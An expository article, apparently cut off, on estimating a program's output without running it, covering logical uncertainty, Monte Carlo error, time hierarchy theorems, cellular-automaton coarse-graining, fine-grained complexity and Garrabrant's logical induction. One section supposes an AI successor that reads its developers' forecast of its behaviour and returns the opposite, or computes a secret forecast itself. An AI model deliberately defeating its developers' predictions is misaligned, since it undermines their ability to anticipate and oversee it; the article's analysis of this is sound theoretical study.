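# Heuristic estimation of a computation's output before running it

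## What it means to estimate a computation before running it

Estimating a computation before running it means forming a best guess about what a program will return without first executing it in full. This is useful because some runs take months or cost a lot of money, and a few are risky enough that people want an answer before they start. Most programs finish in a fraction of a second, so nobody needs to estimate their output.

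Three lines of research, developed mostly separately, address this problem. The first is on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements, including statements about what a program returns. The second is on mechanistic estimates, which people deduce from a program's structure, chiefly from the weights (the learned numbers) of a neural network. The third is on surrogates, models that engineers train on a system's past inputs and outputs and that take less compute to run than the system itself. All three face a difficulty about probability itself, which a single digit of pi can illustrate.

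### A distant digit of pi

The technology companies StorageReview and Micron computed pi to 314 trillion digits on a server that ran for nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The googolth digit (a googol is a one followed by a hundred zeros) is roughly 3 × 10⁸⁵ times further out. Nobody knows whether that digit is odd or even, or is likely to find out by calculating that far, but the definition of pi fixes the answer. Someone who had to bet would reasonably hold a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, of one half that the digit is odd, because five of the ten digits are odd and no known pattern favours them.

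One half is also the right credence for a fair coin that has landed out of sight, but an observer would resolve the two uncertainties differently. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a known program. An observer might be unsure of the output because a hidden coin toss set the input, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and the observer hasn't worked it out. Thinking harder won't reveal the coin toss, so the observer has to look at the coin. The observer can work out the digit's parity just by thinking, and no new observation of the world would help.

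Uncertainty about a digit of pi is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Some of it is harder to resolve than the rest. A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit almost instantly, but the googolth may never be known. Most practical cases also involve empirical uncertainty. For example, town officials who wonder what a flood model will predict for next spring don't know how much rain will fall or what the model will predict for a given amount of rain.

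Mathematicians often face logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues open with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that in 2016 had a good deal of evidence but no proof. Their other example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. They felt tempted to raise their credence in it when Yitang Zhang published a proof in 2014 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Zhang's proof did not settle the conjecture or change any facts about the primes.

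### Why ordinary probability breaks down

Probability theory has no room for any of this. The trouble starts with coherence, the standard requirement on probabilities for logical statements, which Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, set out as follows. Take a formal theory strong enough to express claims about programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Let P give every sentence of the theory a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent only if

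- P(A) = 1 whenever A is a theorem, and
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever the theory proves that A and B cannot both be true.

If the theory proves that A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. This is because A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not-B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

Suppose a program stops and returns 7. The full record of its steps amounts to a proof that it returns 7, so "this program returns 7" is a theorem and a coherent P must give it probability 1. The same holds for every program that stops, however long it takes. A coherent P also gives the true parity of the googolth digit probability 1 and the other parity 0. Such a P describes a reasoner who has already done all possible reasoning. *Embedded Agency* notes that no algorithm can compute such an assignment for a sufficiently rich theory.

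Keeping the credence of one half along with the other rules leads to nonsense, as an entry on the forum LessWrong, *logical uncertainty*, shows. A bettor who can't tell whether the googolth digit is even or odd gives each statement a credence of one half. One of the two statements is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including "I will win a billion dollars". A consequence is at least as probable as what implies it, so the bettor's credence in winning the billion must also be at least one half, and a ticket for that prize should be worth 500 million dollars.

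The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem as early as 1950, and later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone, without new evidence from outside. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play by both sides. Yet a player who studies the board for ten minutes may go from fairly confident of a win to fairly confident of a draw, though no piece has moved. Good regarded these changing assessments as genuine probabilities, and held that a reasoner should weigh the value of more thought against the time and effort it takes.

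The Dutch book argument for coherence holds that incoherent credences commit a person to a series of bets that together are certain to lose money. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) takes up a 1967 reply by the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that whether a loss is certain depends on which possibilities one counts. If only logically possible worlds count, someone who bets on the wrong parity loses in all of them. Hacking counted every world that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, and someone who has not computed the digit has ruled out neither parity, so the loss is not certain. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who fills in a truth table for an unfamiliar formula and grows more certain with each of its four rows. It would be odd to call that student irrational. On Pettigrew's account, only ideal agents with no limits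 on computation or storage are required to have complete logical knowledge.

Under this proposal the person is not irrational, but the proposal does not specify what probability they should assign. If the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) applies only after someone has proved that A implies B, it does not settle what credence to hold before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize proposals of this type for that reason.

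Another possible repair, requiring an algorithm that keeps revising its credences to be coherent only in the limit, is far too weak. *Inductive Coherence* points out that such an algorithm could assign any number to a program's output until it had run the program, then switch to 1 or 0. Its estimate would be useless to someone who wanted to avoid running the program. A useful method has to detect patterns earlier. For example, if a program can return 0 or 1 on a given input but never both, the credences in the two results should sum to at most 1 well before it is practical to find out which is right.

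Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, gather twelve such requirements, many of them from earlier writers. A good reasoner should be calibrated, so that about 30 percent of the claims it assigns a probability of 30 percent turn out to be true. When it has no better basis for an estimate, its credence in a claim should match the rate at which similar claims are true. This rule gives about 10 percent to "this late digit of pi is a 7", as long as there is no efficient way to guess late digits, and it also gives the one half for odd.

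### Four questions about an unrun program

So far we have asked what a program returns on one input. People often want to know something else, and the difficulty depends a good deal on what they ask.

The exact output is the hardest thing to estimate without running a computation, although a single run is enough to find it. Without a run, there may be no useful partial answer. A guess at a parity is either right or wrong, and assigning a probability of one half, however well justified, gives almost no help in predicting it. For other outputs, an approximate answer can be enough, as when a predicted temperature is off by a tenth of a degree but still useful.

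A single run does not give a computation's average output over many inputs, and calculating that average exactly may be infeasible. A language model with a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads) accepts more than 10⁴⁶ different ten-token inputs, far too many to sum over. A decent approximation usually takes little compute, however, because errors on individual inputs tend to cancel. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares the task to a definite integral, which one can approximate from random points but would calculate with a formula if one had it. Wu and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for the equivalent of such formulas in neural networks.

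The chance of a rare output is formally the average of a score that is 1 for each input whose output has some property and 0 for every other input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that when the true chance is well below 1/n, a sample of n runs almost always contains no instance. The estimate is then zero, whether the true chance is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study chances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and warn that such events eventually become certain when models are used on a large scale. Over a billion independent queries, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per query has about a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once, while one with a chance of 10⁻²⁰ would almost certainly not occur.

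Finally, one may want only a score for how good the output is. A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game looks some moves ahead and rates the positions it reaches. Often a comparison is enough. *Inductive Coherence* gives the example of someone who wants to know which of two algorithms will be faster on a particular dataset without running both. An estimator that overrates both candidates by the same amount still picks the right one, so a comparison can be right despite errors that would ruin a prediction of the output itself. However, choosing the highest estimated score among many candidates tends to select those that the estimator has overrated.

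### Sampling and its error

The usual way to get at an average is sampling, also known as Monte Carlo: draw inputs at random, run the program on each, and average the results. Its error has a short derivation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the output from one random run, a measure of how widely outputs scatter. The variance of a single run is σ². Variances of independent runs add, so the total of N runs has variance Nσ², and dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N². That leaves σ²/N. The typical error of the average, its standard error, is the square root:

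standard error = σ / √N

For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" with probability p, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than one half. Carnegie Mellon University's course notes *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024) use this to show that a standard error of 0.01 takes at most 2,500 runs, since 0.5/√2,500 = 0.01. A standard error of 0.001 takes up to 250,000, because each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs. In one trial in the notes, a million random draws put the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls between 0.8 and 0.9 at 0.0275, against a true value of 0.0278. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.00016 for that trial, and the estimate missed by about one and a half times that. A miss of that size is unremarkable, since with many runs about 95 percent of sample averages fall within two standard errors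 of the truth.

The formula for sampling error does not depend on how many variables the input has. Methods that lay a grid over the inputs need work that typically grows exponentially with that number, so sampling remains the standard other methods have to beat for large programs. Sampling does badly on small probabilities. The error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p)/(Np)), so estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10 percent takes about 10¹¹ runs.

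The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the distribution of inputs one cares about. If users later send inputs from a different distribution, the stated error no longer applies. Sampling also requires running the program, though on fewer inputs. This helps when the program takes a lot of computation, but very little when the first run is dangerous.

### What an estimate costs

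A fair comparison between methods needs four quantities: the time to produce one estimate, the time to prepare the estimator beforehand, the time to run the program once, and the size of the error. Leaving one out can easily make a method look good, and comparisons most often omit preparation time. Suppose a simulation takes ten hours per run, and engineers spend 200 runs, or 2,000 hours, collecting data to train a surrogate that then produces each estimate in a minute. The surrogate saves time overall only after it has replaced about 200 further runs. Producing 1,000 estimates this way takes a little over 2,000 hours, including preparation, while 1,000 direct runs would take 10,000. In general, preparation saves time once the number of estimates exceeds A/(r − e), where A is the preparation time, r the time per run and e the time per estimate.

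Sampling needs no preparation, and each estimate takes N runs. Wu and colleagues use it as their baseline, comparing methods by the squared error they reach for a given number of arithmetic operations. For a network with n units in each layer, one run takes on the order of n² operations per layer. Reducing the error to ε times the standard deviation of a single run takes about 1/ε² runs, so the total is on the order of n²/ε² operations per layer. With 256 units per layer and ε = 0.01, sampling takes about 10,000 runs and 650 million multiplications per layer.

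A single number can't fully describe an estimate's error. An error of 0.001 is excellent for a probability near one half but useless for one near 10⁻⁹. The direction of the error can also matter. Parulekar and Liu note that underestimating a rare failure can hide a danger, while overestimating it produces false alarms and wasted checks. And a method that is accurate on average across many programs may still be badly wrong about a particular one. An error guarantee therefore has to specify how wrong the estimate can be, over which cases, and under which assumptions.

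All four quantities are hardest to determine for a successor (a more capable system that a present system or its developers might build next), because running it may be expensive and unsafe, and the available records come from weaker systems. How fast AI systems could improve their own designs depends partly on how far a cheap estimate can replace building and running the successor.

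## Computations that cannot be predicted faster than they run

A quick estimate can replace a run only if some method reaches the answer, or something close enough to it, with less work than the run takes. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that no such method exists for some problems. Other supposed limits are assumed only because nobody has found a shortcut. In the autumn of 2026, some of these turned out to be false, and at least one was proved.

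### The time hierarchy theorem

Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem concerns how many steps a program needs to solve a yes-or-no problem as the input length n grows. *Time Hierarchies* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2007) states that if a time limit T(n) grows faster than t(n) × log t(n), then some problem can be solved within about T(n) steps but not within about t(n) steps. The theorem also requires that a program be able to count out T(n) steps without overrunning, which is true of all the usual limits. For example, n³ grows faster than n² log n, so some problems can be solved in cubic time but not in quadratic time.

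The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor and Alan Turing, and it is easiest to follow with a single predictor. Suppose someone owns a predictor that takes the text of a program and an input, and within one hour returns the yes-or-no answer that the program would give. It is supposed to be right about every program that finishes within ten hours. Now write a program D that does the following:

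1. D takes the text of some program x as its input.
2. D runs the predictor to find out what x returns when x receives its own text.
3. D returns the opposite answer.

No predictor can take only an hour and always be right about whether a program that finishes within ten hours will return "yes" or "no". If one existed, we could write a program D that reads a program's text, uses the predictor to find what that program would return when given its own text, and returns the opposite. D would take little more than an hour, so the predictor should be right about it. But when D is given its own text, it returns "no" if the predictor returns "yes", and "yes" if the predictor returns "no", so the predictor is wrong about D.

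The argument works as long as the predictor finishes at least slightly before the ten-hour limit. If the predictor took the full ten hours, D would overrun the limit and there would be no contradiction. A second predictor could predict D's output correctly in about an hour by running the first predictor and reversing its answer for D. The same construction would then produce another program, whose output the second predictor gets wrong.

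The full proof replaces the predictor with direct simulation to construct one problem that no fast program can solve. A program simulates x on x's own text, stops after T(n) steps, and returns the opposite of x's answer. Any program that finishes within t(n) steps therefore disagrees with the simulating program when given its own text, lengthened with filler if necessary. The factor log t(n) comes from the overhead of simulation, since a fixed machine needs about t log t steps to simulate t steps of an arbitrary one. Fortnow and Santhanam add that each fast program must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could write the correct answers for those inputs into its text.

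The proof does not carry over directly to predictors that use random numbers, as sampling does. A randomized program counts as solving a problem only if it gives the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds on every input. If a program answers "yes" half the time, reversing its answers doesn't change that, so the reversed program may not solve any problem. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) lists the time hierarchies known for randomized programs, which hold only in modified settings, such as one where the program receives an extra bit of advice for each input length. Fortnow and Santhanam do give a version without advice, but its two time limits are very far apart.

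### A successor that reads its own forecast

D has to spend an hour working out what the predictor will answer, but a successor that receives the prediction as part of its input can skip this work. Suppose developers predict that the successor will answer "yes" to a question, and the successor reads the prediction and returns the opposite. The prediction is wrong however much computing went into it. Even a full simulation of the successor fails, because the simulated input would have to include the prediction the developers are trying to make.

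Whether the developers can announce a correct forecast depends on how the successor responds to it. If the forecast is "yes" or "no", the successor can respond in four ways: always answer "yes", always answer "no", repeat the forecast, or give the opposite answer. Only the last makes both possible forecasts wrong.

A numerical prediction can be correct even if announcing it affects the result. Suppose the developers announce the share p of requests that the successor will refuse, and the share it actually refuses, f(p), varies continuously with p. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1, and announcing that value makes the prediction correct. The developers would have to know f fairly well to find it. If f jumps at some threshold, there may be no such value. In that case, logical inductors settle on credences close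 to the threshold.

Keeping the forecast secret helps only to a point, because a successor that has the forecasting program and enough compute to run it can compute the forecast itself, as D does. A more capable successor is more likely to have both. But this shows only what a successor could do. The problem arises only when a program responds to forecasts by contradicting them, and most programs do not.

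### Problems that are hard on most inputs

The diagonal argument has a serious weakness, since D is only guaranteed to make the predictor fail on a single odd input, and a predictor with one flaw may still be useful. *On Average Time Hierarchies* (Goldmann, Grape and Hastad, 1997) shows that in the simplest diagonal construction, a fast program is guaranteed to fail only on inputs that begin with the program's own text. If that text is 1,000 bits long, these make up fewer than one input in 10³⁰⁰.

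Stronger constructions remove the weakness. Goldreich and Wigderson (2000), in *On Pseudorandomness with respect to Deterministic Observers*, construct a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in 2^O(n) steps, that is, within 2 to the power of a fixed multiple of n. Every deterministic program limited to 2ⁿ steps answers correctly on a share of the inputs of length n that is less than

1/2 + 2^(−n/3)

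once n is large enough, where "large enough" depends on the program. A coin toss would be right on half. For inputs of 60 bits the formula allows an advantage over the coin of about one in a million.

The proof represents each program's answers as a row of bits, one for each of the N = 2ⁿ inputs of length n. It needs a row of correct answers that no fast program matches on much more than half of the positions. These answers must be fixed and computable, so Goldreich and Wigderson cannot simply use random coin tosses, though a random row would almost certainly work. They instead search a list of only N² candidate rows, built so that any two positions behave like independent coin tosses across the list. For each fast program, Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often an average strays from its expected value, shows that less than a 2^(−n/3) fraction of the candidates agree with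 it too often. The proof considers fewer than 2^(n/3) programs for length n, so the bad candidates cannot fill the list, and at least one row works against all of these programs. The set of programs considered grows with n so that every fast program is eventually included.

Fortnow and Santhanam give the general form of the theorem. For any suitable time limit T, there is a problem that some program solves within Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed constant, but every deterministic program limited to T steps is right on barely more than half of the inputs. Because the gap between T and Tᵏ is wide, a predictor that took a tenth as long as the run and was usually right would not violate the theorem. The theorem also does not cover randomized predictors. Goldreich and Wigderson point out that the same result against efficient randomized programs would imply that deterministic programs could imitate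 all of them, correctly on average, in less than exponential time.

An answer can be easy to guess even when it takes a long time to determine with certainty, as Goldmann and colleagues' main example shows. Its input is a short string x followed by a long string y, and the answer is "no" only if some extremely short program can print x from y within T steps. Any program that is always correct needs close to T steps on almost every input. But very few strings x can have such a short program, because there are so few short programs. With n = 1,000 and an x of 19 bits, fewer than one input in 10,000 has the answer "no", so always guessing "yes" is nearly always right and requires no computation.

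### Computational irreducibility

Theorists built the hard problems discussed so far to be hard. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed that many simple and natural-looking systems are also hard to predict. In *A New Kind of Science*, he calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself. An idealized planet is reducible, because a formula gives its position on any date without tracing the orbit in between. A faster computer can run the steps of an irreducible system in less time, but MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* notes that this is not a shortcut.

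Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and at every step each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some quickly produce a fixed or repeating pattern. Others produce patterns that look random or contain moving structures that collide, and Wolfram conjectured from experiments that most of these are irreducible.

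In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether computationally irreducible systems remain unpredictable when less detail is enough. They grouped the cells of elementary cellular automata into blocks of N and looked for a way to replace each block with a single coarse cell, along with a new rule for the coarse cells. Running the original rule for N steps and then coarsening had to give the same result as coarsening first and running the new rule for one step. They found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules.

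Rule 146, which looks random, is the clearest success. Each block of three cells is treated as one coarse cell, which is 1 only if all three are 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1, so every run of 1s loses a cell at each end per step. A coarse cell is therefore 1 after s coarse steps exactly when it and the s coarse cells on each side were all 1 at the start. So one can tell whether a given block of rule 146 will be all 1s after three million steps without running any of them.

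The coarse forecast is usually uninformative, though. If the starting row is random, a block is solid after three steps only if nine particular cells all began as 1, which has a one in 512 chance. From then on the forecast is nearly always "not solid", which is correct but leaves seven possible states for the block.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may not be a real test of Wolfram's idea. Israeli and Goldenfeld count only one elementary rule, rule 110, as proven irreducible, because it can carry out any computation. They also found a predictable coarse description of rule 110, but it is trivial, showing only that the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row and never afterwards. Their better example is an artificial system in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so the whole system is irreducible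 even though the digits are predictable.

Computational irreducibility is loosely defined. Israeli and Goldenfeld observe in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Irreducibility is also a property of a rule over all starting rows, and individual rows can be easy to predict. Under rule 110, for example, a row of zeros never changes.

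The time spent finding a coarse description counts as part of an estimator's preparation time. For blocks of N cells there are 2^(2^N) ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each possible block, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could search them all only up to N = 4. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) estimates that the same search at N = 7 would take about 10²⁷ years at a thousandth of a second per attempt. Its own method abandons an assignment as soon as it produces a contradiction, and it finished N = 7 on a laptop. The method found 56 new coarse descriptions linking one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. These rules could therefore already be forecast with less computation, but finding out how required a better search.

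### Conjectured limits

Irreducibility is unproven for nearly every system people apply it to, and so are most claims that a useful problem has no fast solution. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that hard problems exist but rarely helps show that a particular practical problem is one of them. Researchers in fine-grained complexity, the study of exact running times, therefore assume a few hypotheses and derive other limits from them. One hypothesis is that no method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, improves on n² steps by any power of n. Another makes the same claim about n³ steps for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points.

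Both hypotheses are false. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995, for whole numbers of moderate size. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and they simplified and extended it. A follow-up, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared the same month.

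The speed-ups are too small to make 3SUM noticeably faster in practice. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method saves less than 2 percent of the work, even assuming it adds no overhead. Under the same assumption, n would have to reach about 10³⁷⁶ before the new method halved the work.

It matters more as a lesson about evidence. Decades of work had produced only improvements smaller than any power of n, and researchers had shown that both problems reduce to a third, about triangles in sparse networks, that many regarded as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that "the evidence seemed good". But the same reductions meant that one new algorithm for a lopsided version of the triangle problem sped up everything that reduced to it. The algorithm computes only the wanted entries of a large matrix product and skips operations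 that serve only the others, so it takes fewer steps than writing out the full product would. It does not refute two well-known hypotheses of the same type, for the logic problem CNF-SAT and for finding orthogonal vectors.

People have also expected shortcuts that turned out not to exist. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that multiplying two n-by-n matrices would need only about n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI has since proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better than about n^2.25.

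The expected limit held in another case, computing the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of operations that grows only as a power of n. The proved minimum is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method, so much faster methods may exist. The limit also applies only to the exact value. In the early 2000s, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized method that approximates the permanent of a matrix without negative entries as closely as one likes in polynomial time.

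A failed search for a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, and the failure mostly reflects who searched and what tools they used.

### Two theorems that replace one kind of run with another

Two results from 2026 guarantee that one kind of computation can be replaced by another that uses less of some resource. The first is L = BPL, which OpenAI proved in its release of 6 October and Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, about enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. BPL is the class for programs with the same memory limit that may also toss coins and must be right at least two thirds of the time. The theorem is that the two classes are the same. One can therefore run a deterministic program once and get the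 right answer with certainty, instead of repeating a randomized program and taking a majority vote. The deterministic program needs no random draws and little extra memory, but it may take many more steps.

The second is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which compares quantum computers with ordinary ones. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, states the conjecture for polynomials of degree d that take n bits as input and have values between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably from input to input, then some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d. A bit's influence is how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips.

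The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with a degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the input. An ordinary program can estimate this probability by repeatedly finding the most influential bit, reading it, and putting its value into the polynomial. Once the remaining polynomial hardly varies, the program stops and returns the polynomial's average. On most inputs, this average is close to the true probability, and the number of reads is at most a fixed power of the number the quantum algorithm makes.

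The guarantee limits the number of input reads but not the running time. Choosing which bit to read next may take an enormous amount of computing, so the estimator could make few reads and still be far slower than the quantum computer. The guarantee also covers most inputs, not all. Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that an exponential advantage in reads now provably requires structure in the input. The theorem does not affect Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers, which relies on such structure in the form of a hidden repeating pattern.

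### What the limits leave open

The hierarchy theorems are about exact answers, but a statistic of those answers can still be easy to estimate. In Goldreich and Wigderson's problem, single answers are almost impossible to guess quickly. Their theorem applies to a program that always answers "yes" and to one that always answers "no", because both are very fast, so each is right on less than 1/2 + 2^(−n/3) of the inputs. The share of inputs whose answer is "yes" must therefore lie within 2^(−n/3) of one half, so the average is known almost exactly without solving any case.

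Some averages are harder to estimate. A program can ignore its random input and run D, and its average output is then D's answer, so no fast method can estimate the averages of all programs. Obfuscated programs, whose authors scramble the code to hide what it does, are a less contrived example of the difficulty.

The theorems also concern whole classes of inputs or programs. For a single computation with a fixed input, a program that simply prints the right answer is a fast and perfectly accurate predictor, but the difficulty is finding that program. The diagonal argument shows only that any given predictor fails to predict some program in a large class. A successor is one particular program, so the argument does not show that predicting a smarter system requires an equally smart one. Whether a method that uses little compute works on a given successor depends on how developers built and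 trained that successor, and on whether they need its exact output or only an average.

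## Logical induction: probabilities for statements not yet proved

No fast predictor can be right about every program, but a method might still pick up every pattern that a fast program could find. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues made this idea precise with a betting market. Their algorithm assigns a credence to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what a program returns, and revises these credences while a theorem prover works in the background. The credences can become accurate long before the prover gets through the program's run. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it is unclear how much they help someone who has to predict one program's output by a deadline.

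### A market in unproved statements

The model divides time into numbered days. Each day the theorem prover may add theorems to a finite list, and it never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The prover eventually determines what any halting program returns, but it does so very late if the program runs for a long time.

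Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each share, and this price is the algorithm's credence in the sentence.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and returns orders to buy or sell shares at that day's prices. Its running time must be polynomial in n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Traders can therefore compute for longer each day, but not long enough to run programs whose running time grows exponentially. A trader's orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly.

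A trader can make money without any information about whether a sentence is true. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a trader compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one. The two shares always pay the same amount, so the trader keeps the difference in price.

A share's value is uncertain until the prover settles its sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". They value the trader's cash and shares under each labelling. A trader exploits the market if these total values, over all days and all labellings still possible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

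Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the sentence on day t, the trader has risked at most t × 50 cents by then. From that day on, every open labelling makes each share worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose the prover establishes "A or B" but can never prove or refute either one alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and they are worth at least $10 under every labelling consistent with what has been proved.

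A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it by making an unlimited amount of money from a limited stake. This is weaker than the Dutch book requirement, which a bettor fails as soon as a bookmaker has worked out one more digit of pi than the bettor has. The logical induction criterion considers only traders with limited computing time, and it allows them to make a limited amount of money.

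### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices, whatever theorem prover it works with. On day n their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every polynomial-time trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders if they could push the copy's losses past its budget under some open labelling.
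3. It adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The sum acts as one combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders that day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars under every labelling.

Such prices always exist. The proof adjusts any set of prices by raising each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make money. The algorithm tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds one that is close enough.

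Over all days, then, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The budgets and weights ensure that all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If the copy of trader k with budget b gains G dollars, the combined trader gains at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2. This must be less than 1, so

G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

Now suppose some trader exploited the market. Its losses would be limited, so a copy with a budget larger than those losses would place the same orders from day k onwards. The copy's profits would then grow without limit, which is impossible.

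### A program too slow to check

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a program whose running time grows very quickly with its input n. The program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but the theory has no general proof of this. Let sentence n be "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n". This sentence is quick to write down, but the prover has to run the program to confirm it. Suppose it confirms sentence n on day 10ⁿ.

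Suppose also that on day n the market prices sentence n at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the prover to confirm the sentence, and make 40 cents. It then buys again the next time the current day's sentence costs less than 95 cents. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than a dollar. If the price fell below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would make at least 5 cents infinitely often and so exploit the market. So from some day onwards, sentence n must cost at least 95 cents on day n. The same argument works for any other price below a dollar, so the credence tends to 1.

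The market's lead over the prover therefore keeps growing. If the market has learned the pattern by day 1,000, it assigns sentence 1,000 a probability close to 1 on that day, although the prover will not confirm the sentence until day 10^1000. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

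However, the argument gives no reason to expect the market to pick up the pattern by day 1,000. The trader buys sentence 1 on day 1 and collects on day 10, then buys sentence 10 and collects on day ten billion. Its next purchase pays off on day 10^(ten billion). Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader because it makes the proof easy, and note that a cleverer one would profit sooner.

The same kind of argument constrains the credences in each possible output. Exactly one of "returns 0", "returns 1" and "returns 2" is true for each input. If the three shares together cost $1.10, a trader can sell one of each, later pay out $1, and keep 10 cents. In the long run, the three credences must therefore add up to 1. Similarly, if the slow program returns 0 whenever a second program returns an error on the same input, the credence in "returns 0" must in the long run be at least as high as the credence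 in "the second program returns an error". Neither constraint determines which output is correct.

### Theorems about unrun computations

The general results concern efficiently generated sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, where a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. The computation that φₙ describes can take any amount of time. Pₙ(φₙ) is the credence in φₙ on day n.

The theorem behind the worked example is as follows:

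- If the theory proves every φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.
- If the theory refutes every φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.

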